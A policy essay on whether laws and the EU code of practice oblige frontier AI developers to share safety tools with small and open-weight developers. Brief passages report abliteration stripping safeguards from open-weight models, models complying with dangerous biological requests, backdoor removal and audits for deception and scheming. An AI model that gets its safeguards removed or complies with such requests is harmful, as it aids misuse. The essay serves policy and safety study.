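# Do duties to share AI safety tools reach small and open-weight developers?

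## What it would mean to require safety tooling to be shared

Laws on the safety of advanced AI mostly require a company to manage the risks of its own models. A duty to share safety tooling would also require it to give other developers the tests, filters and monitoring systems it built for its own use. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, have the most to share. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The intended recipients are smaller firms, academic groups, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

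*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international frontier AI legislation by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four common requirements. A developer must write a safety framework and keep it current, disclose it publicly (often with redactions), assess its model for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against catastrophic outcomes. Nearly all the legislative frameworks also require security for the model itself, and most protect whistleblowers. A company could meet all these requirements without giving its safety tools to anyone. Disclosure comes closest to sharing, since another developer can read a published framework and imitate it, but a redacted description of a test is much less useful than the test itself. The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, did take up a tool-sharing commitment.

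A regulator can judge whether a company has met a duty to make its own model safe by examining that company, its model and its paperwork. A duty to supply safety tools also involves a recipient. The supplier can do everything the law requires and still leave the recipient's model unchanged, because the recipient did not qualify for the tools, could not accept the licence or had nobody to install the software.

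### What counts as safety tooling

Safety tooling is what developers use to find or reduce a model's risks: evaluations, test software, safety classifiers, monitoring systems, filtered datasets, guidance and engineering help.

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes one for biological risk. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, of which 398 are dangerous requests that a model should refuse from ordinary users and 144 are harmless ones that it should answer. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

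Test software runs evaluations and records the results. Marshall and colleagues ran their evaluations on Inspect, a free package from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Another example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. One AI model, the auditor, converses with the model being tested in simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made starting points for these conversations, and the software works on any language model.

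A safety classifier is a model that labels harmful text in another model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one that anyone can download. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the classifier reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI reports that this suits developers who lack enough examples to train their own classifier. The accompanying *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI wrote with the safety organisation ROOST, explains how to draft these policies and connect the results to a working moderation system.

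Monitoring a model in use is a hosted safeguard, meaning it works only while the developer runs the model on servers it controls. OpenAI monitors its Astra model's full trajectories, meaning everything the model does on a task, including its written reasoning, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Filtering training data is a portable safeguard, because its effect stays in the model when others run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a multi-stage filter from 2025 that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model afterwards, but also removed many harmless documents.

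The last kind is engineering help, which means sharing people's time rather than a file. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the company gave four outside organisations early access to its Inkling model before publishing it. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

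The cost of supplying one more recipient differs a good deal between these kinds. Another copy of Petri costs its makers almost nothing, while each new round of expert testing costs about as much as the one before. A duty that covers only "tools" could also leave out expert testing.

### Who would receive it

The first two groups of recipients, small firms and academic groups, are the small developers. They train models, or substantially modify other people's, with far less money, computing power and staff than a frontier developer. Open-weight developers, the third group, can be any size. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model.

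Small developers and open-weight developers overlap only in part. Casper and colleagues' list of the ten organisations whose 2025 models were downloaded most from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, includes Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI would be a supplier under most versions of a sharing duty and, because it published gpt-oss, a possible recipient under some. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, also count a smaller organisation, the nonprofit Allen AI, among the prominent publishers of open models. A start-up that adapts a model and sells access to it without publishing its weights is a small developer but not an open-weight one.

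There are also many model publishers who fit the usual picture of a "developer" badly. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, those published by unaffiliated individuals received about a third of downloads. Many of the most popular publishers were intermediaries who compress, retrain or repackage other people's models. A compressed copy is not obviously a new model, so a drafter would have to decide whether its publisher should count as a recipient.

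Who benefits from a duty to share therefore depends on whether it covers "small" or "open-weight" developers. A duty to share with small developers would exclude Alibaba, whose models are among the most widely used in the world. Covering open-weight developers instead could require Anthropic to give safety tools to Google, while a start-up with a closed product would get nothing. Legal thresholds, which set the level of computation or revenue at which duties begin, sort developers by size and mostly don't address this problem.

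### Why a gap might matter

The worry is that capable models reach the public with few safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by an estimated six to twelve months. They also read the technical reports for ten leading open models to see what safety work the developers described. Six reports mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. One, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, covered tests of what the model could do after being retrained for harm. None mentioned training a model to resist such tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing its copies.

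Developers may have taken steps they did not report, as the paper notes, and several of these companies have published separate classifiers for their models. But most of them are rich. If Microsoft and Google have little to report on tampering tests, lack of money is not the reason, so free tools might not change much. Casper and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation: private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, and some of the methods are still immature.

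Models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous biological requests. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found that the most cautious, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of requests, while the least cautious, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, refused 5.6%. Closed models were not always more cautious than open-weight ones. Claude Sonnet 4, also from Anthropic, refused only 28.1%, while the most cautious open-weight model refused 47.1%. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 requests, and adding other models raised the total only to 388, so someone refused by a strict model needs just one lax model. These figures measure whether an answer contained the requested content, not whether it was correct or would help anybody in a laboratory.

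Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, got different results. In its tests of more than 130 models, described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five failed, and open and closed models scored about the same. The models that failed every time were those whose safeguards someone had removed after release, a procedure known as abliteration. Abliteration lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Free tools can do this to a small model in minutes, and the people who use them will not install a classifier just because a frontier developer has shared one.

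That limits what a duty to supply could achieve, but the duty would still have some use. A developer with good tampering tests can find out before release what its model will do once the safeguards are removed. Testing before release is important because nobody can recall published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. It is more important for larger models, because *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points to evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and the same model without safeguards grows with model size.

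Any safety work the developer leaves undone falls to the people who run the model. In joint guidance, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn organisations that they may have to provide controls that a closed provider would have handled (covered in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

### Whether the law should require sharing

The closest detailed proposal to a requirement to share safety tooling is in *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which would require every laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters, be trained on the same data, and carry a licence that lets outsiders study it freely. The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier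 training budget. Its argument depends on safety methods developed on small models also working on large ones. In one experiment it cites, researchers removed a planted backdoor from a small model and transferred the fix to two larger ones, where the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. However, the largest model in the steering experiments it describes had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The proposal would also provide a model to study rather than a safety tool, so a small developer would benefit only after someone else had used the analog to build a tool that also worked on the small developer's model.

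Others think small developers should be left alone. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants mandatory safety rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not for start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. The fear, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, is that a large company could easily meet rules that would force a smaller one to build a department. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds a reason to expect good results from governing only the frontier: the leading firms' practices are likely to become a benchmark for everyone else.

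An exemption saves a small firm money but gives it nothing to test with, and a benchmark is of limited use to a firm that cannot afford to meet it. Ball himself observes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, so one of frontier developers' main practices will not spread to them by example. He also expects the frontier to keep moving, so a fixed threshold set around today's largest models will eventually cover smaller firms that lack the means to comply. If he is right, an exemption may only postpone the need for tools.

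A third camp considers some tools dangerous to share, because a good test of whether a model will help with a biological weapon has to include good questions about such weapons. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 107 tasks of this general kind for *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They published two as examples and restrict access to the full set. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI firms already use before releasing models, withholds only one prompt, about evading the screening of DNA orders, and argues that wide use of the rest is worth the risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides its chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities and private tests of high-risk abilities.

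This last objection is strong for a minority of tools. It barely applies to Petri or a guide to writing moderation policies, and even the biological tests can be shared with developers who pass a check. The objection is a reason to decide separately for each tool who may receive it, but every check on recipients will exclude some small developers.

### How far a duty reaches

Reach is the outcome of a chain, and simple arithmetic describes it:

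developers reached = N × e × a × u

N is the number of developers in the target group, and e is the share of them who are eligible under the rule. Among eligible developers, a is the share who receive an offer of tools on workable terms, including price, licence and any vetting. Among developers with such an offer, u is the share who can and do use the tools, which requires staff, hardware and a tool that fits their needs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety in AI, reports that developers often struggle to find classifiers that meet their requirements for behaviour, speed and performance, and several of the filters it surveys handle only English.

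An invented example shows how quickly the losses build up. Suppose that 60% of 200 developers are eligible, half of those get a workable offer, and 40% of those with an offer use the tools. That leaves 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 24 developers using them, or 12% of the group. If a legislature made all 200 eligible, the number would rise only to 40, because half would still lack a workable offer and 60% of the rest would not use the tools. If eligibility stayed at 60% but everyone with a workable offer used the tools, the number would rise to 60.

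Even 40 is probably too high, since it assumes that the newly eligible developers are like the rest. Those whom a rule left out at first may well have the fewest engineers. If only 20% of those offered the tools used them, the 80 newcomers would add 8 developers instead of 16, and the total would be 32.

The number of developers also doesn't measure risk. Lambert and Brand found that six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Mistral. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. If one developer among the 200 had half the group's downloads, a programme that equipped only that developer would cover as much use as one that equipped the other 199.

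Downloads are a rough guide to how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same small models repeatedly and a single download can serve a whole company. A popular model with few dangerous abilities may also matter less than an obscure one with many, so a sensible weighting would have to consider both what a model can do and how many people have it.

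## The European code's tool-sharing commitment, from draft to final text

The European Union nearly adopted a duty to supply safety tools, and successive drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI show how that duty disappeared. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, but signing does not prove compliance. Independent experts wrote the code in four working groups, with help from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

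The code's safety rules apply only to providers of systemic-risk models, the AI Act's class of the most capable models, so few companies would have supplied tools. Officials expected 5 to 15, according to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft. Far more could have received them, because neither the second draft nor the third limited sharing to signatories.

### What large developers would have shared

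The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) covers sharing in Measure 10.8. Signatories would commit to making their best practices for gathering evidence about risks widely accessible, and to "striving" to make evaluation tools available where appropriate, especially to other model providers and outside evaluators. Those with significant in-house tooling and experience would aim to share their expertise with SMEs and newer providers. Signatories could also choose to share some evaluation data.

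The wording was firmest on sharing guides to good practice, which take little effort to share but are of little use to a small developer with nobody to build the tests they describe. An experienced engineer's time would help such a developer much more, but signatories only had to aim to share it. The measure also belonged to a commitment on collecting evidence, so it covered evaluations and not safety classifiers, monitoring systems or filtered training data.

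The drafters' scheme depended on some sharing, as Measure 10.2 shows. Signatories had to run state-of-the-art evaluations, and a proposed indicator set a target of 80% for evaluations used at the highest level of risk, with no lower figure for SMEs. But the drafters encouraged SMEs to concentrate on running existing open-source evaluations, while larger signatories would try to improve on the public ones. Tests on which models already score near the maximum did not count as state of the art. If large companies had built better tests and kept them private, the public tests would have gone out of date, and an SME relying on them would have missed its target.

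Measure 10.8 also covered the channels for sharing tools. The drafters preferred sharing through the AI Office or another public body. Until such a channel existed, they encouraged signatories to use industry organisations, as long as no strict membership requirement or other restriction excluded potential competitors. This was probably the most useful sentence in the measure for a small developer, because the condition was not softened by the word "striving". A membership fee that only large companies could pay would arguably have broken it.

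### What the indicators would have counted

A company can strive and fail, so a regulator would have found it hard to prove that anyone had broken the commitment on tools. The second draft therefore proposed two numerical indicators:

- the number of relevant parties with whom a signatory had shared guidance on best practice, with a target of 10 for large signatories and zero for SMEs;
- the number of new evaluation tools it had shared with at least five other providers or evaluators, with a target of three for large signatories, and zero both for SMEs and for providers who "substantially release open-source models".

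Sharing three tools with five recipients each makes 15 transfers. The same five recipients could take all three tools, and none of them had to be small. If six large companies had signed and each had given three tools to the other five, they would have made 90 transfers and all met their targets without any tool reaching an SME, a university or anyone else outside the group.

A company trying to reach five recipients with the least effort would also have chosen the most capable ones, because a rival laboratory or a professional evaluator can install a tool from its documentation, whereas a small developer may need weeks of help. The indicators did not measure whether recipients used a tool, so one that five organisations received and never opened would have counted in full. They also set no time limit for the sharing.

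The zero target for open-source providers is harder to defend than the one for SMEs. If Alibaba had signed, it would have had to give guidance to ten parties but no tools, despite its size. The draft did not define "substantially", so a company like Google, which sells closed models and publishes open ones, could have argued that it was exempt too. Companies that publish weights are also the most likely to have built tests for what happens to a model after other people modify it, and other open-weight developers need those tests most. The drafters said they had considered which methods suit open-source releases and had tried to reduce the burden on SMEs. That explains a lighter load for a nonprofit with thirty staff, but not for a large company that publishes its weights.

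### Rigorous testing for licensees, with optional help

In Measure 10.5 of the second draft, small firms appeared in a different role, as licensees. A developer that published or licensed a model without building a product on it would have had to require each licensee, through its licence terms, to evaluate the model in a system like the one the licensee planned to deploy. The licensee's tests had to be as rigorous as the developer's own, with some allowance for the licensee's resources. For the most severe risks, the draft elsewhere described this standard as review as thorough as a major machine-learning conference's. Under the draft, the developer "may" provide the scientific information and tooling needed.

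A ten-person company building a legal assistant on a downloaded systemic-risk model would therefore have had a contractual duty to test it. The much larger company enforcing that duty would have had no duty to help. The allowance for resources might have relieved the small company, but the drafters did not say how much less a small licensee could do.

A group of model providers also objected to the measure. Their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that such licence terms contradict open-source principles and that nobody could comply with them. The objection about compliance is right, because the publisher of a freely downloadable model does not know who has it and so cannot check whether they tested it.

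The third draft dropped the mandatory licence terms. Signatories who lacked the information to assess how others used their model would instead use best efforts to get it from licensees and downstream providers, taking account of the size and capacity of SMEs. This change removed the burden those terms had placed on small firms, but it also removed the only passage that had linked a small firm's testing duty to a supply of tools for that test.

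### What respondents said about sharing

The providers used one sentence of their joint position paper to ask for the removal of Measure 10.8, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act and raised concerns over intellectual property and competition.

The complaint about scope has some merit, because the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate the risks of those models, and it is hard to derive from this a duty to help an unrelated developer test a different one. The complaint about intellectual property is weaker, since the second draft already let signatories withhold commercially sensitive information where the commercial interest outweighed the safety benefit. The providers did not say what they meant by competition. If they feared that sharing among rivals might look like collusion, the ban on exclusive membership partly addressed this. If they feared losing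 an advantage, they had a reason to dislike the measure, but regulators need not share that concern.

Other industry papers said less about sharing itself. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, also from the lobby register, complained that the indicators in general "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected to a related expectation, that companies give outside evaluators engineering support and computing budgets. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* accepted that model providers can offer tools and best practices to help others meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but opposed obliging providers to test those systems or require others to test them.

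ACT | The App Association, a trade group representing small firms, wrote that the third draft sidelined SMEs in practice and lacked concrete tools for them, by which it meant templates, checklists and worked examples that would reduce the need for lawyers and technical experts. It particularly disliked a measure that held evaluations to the standard of leading journals and conferences unless an SME notified the AI Office and agreed on an alternative. It did not ask for frontier developers' test software in its comments. App developers are not typical of firms that train models, but the comments suggest that many small companies saw paperwork as their most urgent problem.

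### The third draft: a firmer duty with a narrower trigger

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the same chairs and vice-chairs rewrote the commitment as Measure II.4.10. It stated that large signatories "shall share tools and best practices" for evaluating models and for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, rather than only strive to do so. The word "mitigating" widened the duty a good deal, because it could cover safety classifiers and filters as well as tests. The drafters also listed possible recipients: other model providers (especially SMEs), downstream providers, independent assessors and academic institutions.

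Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that the draft "backtracks" on sharing evaluations and their data, which it said the previous version had explicitly encouraged large companies to share. The second draft had only permitted this and advised caution. The new text was stricter, because although sharing data remained optional, signatories now "must not" share it where it could help someone cause harm, where it could spoil a test, or where public security or commercial secrecy outweighed the benefit.

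So Hugging Face was right about data, while the duty to share tools had become firmer. But tools and data are hard to separate, because the third draft counted a test's inputs as data. On that reading, a company would have had to share the software that runs a biological-risk test but could have kept every question. A small developer can already get such software free from the British government, but it often lacks the questions, which take specialists a long time to write.

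The new duty also required signatories to share only when this was necessary to assess or mitigate the risks of *their own* models. The drafters justified this condition on the grounds that models interact, so one system's failure can set off another's. They may have meant the condition to answer the complaint about scope, since it ties sharing to the risks that the AI Act makes a provider responsible for. It fits some cases well. If a bank's agent, built on a frontier model, negotiates with a supplier's agent built on a small one, the frontier developer has its own reason to want the small model tested.

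The condition fits badly with the cases that usually cause the most worry about open-weight models. When someone runs a poorly safeguarded model alone on a laptop and asks it about pathogens, the model isn't interacting with anything else. The frontier developer could truthfully have replied that this didn't raise its own model's risks, so it had no need to share. The company would have made that judgment first, and the AI Office would have had to show that it was wrong.

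Two other changes affected small developers. The draft dropped the rule against exclusive membership. Signatories would instead reach as many relevant actors as possible, for instance by publishing source code, and could use secure channels run by industry organisations for tools that needed more restricted sharing. The draft no longer specified who had to be admitted to such a channel.

The second change was a duty on recipients. SMEs that signed would satisfy the measure by making best efforts to use what larger signatories shared. No other version of the code dealt with take-up in this way. The drafters had recognised that sharing a tool does not ensure its use, but the duty would have had little effect, because only an SME with its own systemic-risk model would have had any reason to sign up to these rules, and such firms were rare.

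The drafters also removed the indicators, which were the code's only count of who received tools. They explained that companies could game the indicators and that the indicators might have created perverse incentives. Both points are fair, as the arithmetic above suggests, and a company could also have split one tool into three to reach its target. But the drafters could have made a simple repair by requiring two of the five recipients of each tool to be SMEs or academic groups. Every large signatory would then have had to make at least six transfers to such groups.

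### How good were the reasons for caution?

The drafters gave three reasons for holding back: people might misuse the test data, leaks might ruin the tests, and sharing might take staff away from safety work.

Misuse is a serious risk only for the minority of tools with dangerous content, such as biological tests. The third draft raised the concern that someone could use such a test set to train a model to perform the dangerous task well.

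The harm from leaked test questions depends on what the test measures. Suppose a model would refuse half of the 400 dangerous requests in a test. If 100 of them leak into its training data and it learns to refuse all of those, it will refuse 100 + (0.5 × 300) = 250, and its score will rise from 50% to 62.5%, though it is no better at refusing new requests. A leak from a test of dangerous knowledge would usually make the model look more capable than it is, which would at least lead to extra care. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for tests of refusal, because a leak makes the model look safer than it is.

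The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients, which is a problem for anyone who wants wide access. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a test in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with five recipients and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, with fifty. These figures are invented, but with almost any plausible ones, a secret test shared with hundreds of small developers would almost certainly leak eventually.

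Small developers do not need copies of the test data, though. In a note on rigorous testing, the drafters mentioned test sets that independent third parties hold in isolation. A small developer could give such a third party access to its model and get back a score without seeing the questions. The drafters suggested this as a way to keep results valid and did not connect it with sharing. It would have answered most of their objection to sharing data, but somebody would have to fund the third party.

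Under the second draft, signatories had to make sure that sharing did not take away from their own safety research, and to consider hiring engineers so that existing researchers' workload stayed the same. The third draft kept the substance. Suppose that preparing a tool for outsiders takes eight weeks of an engineer's time and supporting each recipient takes one. Meeting the old target would then have taken (3 × 8) + (15 × 1) = 39 weeks, or less than a year of one engineer's work. Even if the real figure were five times higher, a company that trains frontier models could spare the staff. That much work would strain a laboratory of thirty people, which is a good reason for the zero target for SMEs.

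The wording of the safeguard was a greater risk than the cost. The third draft required a signatory to ensure that sharing would "neither reduce nor restrict" its own capacity to assess and mitigate risk. Almost any help takes time from someone who knows the tool, so a strict reading would have given a reluctant company a reason to refuse nearly everything beyond publishing code.

### What survived in July 2025

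Shortly before the code was finished, EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, asked in a joint industry statement for a significantly simpler and less prescriptive text. The third draft had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the final version, is shorter and has ten, none of which is a commitment to share tools. The drafts included notes explaining each change, but the final chapter has none, so it does not record whether the sharing commitment was dropped because of the objection about scope, the general wish for brevity or something else.

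One remnant of the draft commitment is in recital (e), where signatories recognise the advantages of "collaborative efficiency", for example through sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure. A recital helps people interpret the commitments but does not add one, so a company that shares nothing does not breach recital (e).

Tool-sharing also appears in Measure 5.1, which requires signatories to put appropriate safety mitigations in place and gives eight examples. The fifth is offering tools that other actors can use to mitigate the risks "stemming from the model". The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum that signatories must meet, but the drafters introduced this list with "examples", so a company can choose other items and ignore the fifth. The glossary also defines "the model" as a systemic-risk model, which in context means the signatory's own.

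Giving a filter to a business that uses the frontier developer's model therefore counts under the code, but giving the same filter to a start-up for its own, unrelated model does not. The code's example could also cover some open-weight developers, such as a small firm that retrains a systemic-risk model published by a signatory. The resulting risks may still stem from the signatory's model, so tools for that firm would fit the example, though the signatory can choose whether to offer them.

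The final code's duty to supply outsiders mainly covers access to the signatory's model. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, to those versions' written reasoning, where it exists, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The main exception is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer can already treat as a safe reference.

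An academic group could benefit from this by studying a frontier model more closely than it otherwise could. But it would not get anything designed for testing a model it had trained itself.

Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 go a little further. Before release, signatories must normally have independent evaluators test the model, and must give them adequate time, computing budgets and engineering support, along with relevant information that can include test sets and past results. This is nearly everything a small developer would want, and the drafters kept it despite industry's objections to this kind of support. But the support is for testing the signatory's model. Evaluators must have information security in place and agree to protect any commercially confidential material they need. A university team that received a private test on those terms probably could not run it on its own model.

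### Relief for small signatories

Samwald and colleagues mention SMEs in several places, usually alongside small mid-caps, which are companies somewhat above the SME limits. The recitals say that simplified ways of complying should be possible where proportionate. Small signatories may include less detail in their reports to the AI Office on each model. They may make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk, where a larger company would normally use a committee or another independent body. If they have trouble arranging access for outside evaluators, or finding evaluators to test a model before release, they may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources".

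Most of these provisions reduce what a small company has to do. Only the last offers it any help, and the public office that would provide that help can refuse. No provision requires a larger company to help a smaller one.

The third draft had also let SMEs agree with the AI Office on an alternative to the draft's standards for rigorous evaluation. The final appendix on rigour has no such clause, though it also drops the comparison with leading journals. Signatories of every size must run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The glossary defines state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves. A small company entering this class would therefore have to improve on the methods its largest competitors accept, and those competitors would have no duty to show it how the methods work. Signatories need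 to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive material removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

A small signatory can save effort in one way by relying on another developer's safety work. The final code lets a company treat its model as similarly safe to a reference model that has already gone through the full process, provided that the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks and that no known difference makes it materially riskier. The company can then skip the external evaluations. But it must know enough about the reference model. The code assumes it does if the model is its own or if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A small company could therefore use another developer's model this way mainly when that developer had published the weights and a good deal of documentation.

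A less visible loss was the second draft's requirement that evaluations be portable, meaning that outside researchers and engineers could easily implement them. The draft proposed that 25% of a large signatory's evaluations be fully portable. The drafters cut this requirement from the third draft because, they said, the reproducibility rules and the sharing measure already covered it. They later cut the sharing measure too. The reproducibility rules remain, and a company can show that it meets them by, among other things, securely releasing its data and code to the AI Office. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so giving it this material does not make the material available to small developers.

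The change soon appeared in a sample safety framework that developers can copy, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The version based on the third draft had a heading for sharing tools and best practices, just before the one on monitoring models after release. The August 2025 version, written for the final code, goes from evaluation standards to monitoring without that heading.

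Even the third draft would have bound only companies that chose to sign. About 26 companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta, whose Llama models are among the best-known open-weight ones, had already refused. A later revision could restore the sharing measure, since the AI Act lets the AI Office encourage updates to the code. But under the third draft's preamble, signatories would have to sign any update themselves, so a company that did not want to share its tools could decline.

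## Which developers the laws bind and which they exempt

The final code left tool-sharing optional, so any duty to share would have to come from legislation. The main candidates are the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws require developers to give a good deal of information to regulators, the public and sometimes customers. California's law does not require developers to give safety tools to other developers, and the main duties in New York and Illinois follow the Californian model. The AI Act comes closer to requiring this, but mostly where a small firm builds on another company's model rather than training its own.

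### Europe: documents for customers

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them. Basic duties start at about 10^23 FLOP and the full safety duties at 10^25, as CSIS explains. Models above the upper threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, but the AI Office can release them from the safety duties. It can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI knew of about 18 models above 10^25, three of them above 10^26.

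This test does not depend on a developer's revenue or on whether it has signed the code. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still covers it. A company that refuses to sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and may receive more requests for information than a signatory would (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

Article 53 contains the Act's main documentation duties. In the text adopted in 2024, a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give documentation to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The documentation for downstream providers must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for those providers to meet their own obligations. An annex lists what this documentation must contain, including the model's intended tasks, architecture,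 accepted inputs and some information about its training data.

A start-up building a product on a frontier model can therefore learn what the developer believes the model's limits are, but it cannot demand the tests that revealed them, and the developer may protect its trade secrets. A start-up that trains its own model is not a downstream provider, so it has no claim to any documentation.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties if their licence lets people freely use, modify and redistribute them and the developer publishes the weights and information on architecture and use. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory, and the exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. The exemption disadvantages other small firms, because a start-up that builds on an exempt model loses its right to downstream documentation. The published information partly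 makes up for this, but a description of a model's architecture reveals little about how the model fails.

The Act's strongest duty to help another company is in Article 25. When a company builds a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, it and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance it needs to comply with the Act. In principle that could include running the supplier's tests or talking to one of its engineers. But the parties negotiate the terms, and a small company has little bargaining power against a frontier developer, which can also bar high-risk uses in its terms of service. A small firm can also owe assistance to a larger one, such as a bank that buys its component for a high-risk system. Suppliers who publish their components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component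 is a general-purpose model.

Article 62 requires public authorities to support SMEs. National governments must give SMEs with an office in the EU priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. They must also organise training and answer questions about the Act, while the AI Office provides templates. ACT, the small firms' trade group, wanted similar support from the code. The support would help a company fill in a risk assessment but not measure the risk.

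The Digital Omnibus amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. They extend to small mid-caps several of the measures that simplify compliance for SMEs, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that national authorities now have until August 2027, later than the original deadline, to open at least one regulatory sandbox, and that the AI Office may create an EU-level sandbox with priority for SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps. The delay hurts small developers more than the wider eligibility helps them, since they can't use priority access until a sandbox opens.

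Another amendment lets providers of any AI system or model process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, this legal basis covered only high-risk systems. A small developer can now run some bias tests that it could not lawfully run before, if it can get the data.

### Three states with the same two tiers

The American state laws set a higher computation threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

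Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours of any imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

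The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations therefore has reporting duties but faces no fine under the act for breaching them. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

All this information goes to the state or the public. A frontier developer may redact what it publishes as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A detailed biological test could be redacted on several of those grounds. The closest SB 53 comes to practical help is a plan for a public computing cluster, which depends on the legislature funding it.

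California's law does not exempt open-weight models. Deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights triggers the same report as selling access. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and retrains it with little computation is probably not covered.

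According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers above the earlier $100 million, the analysis says.

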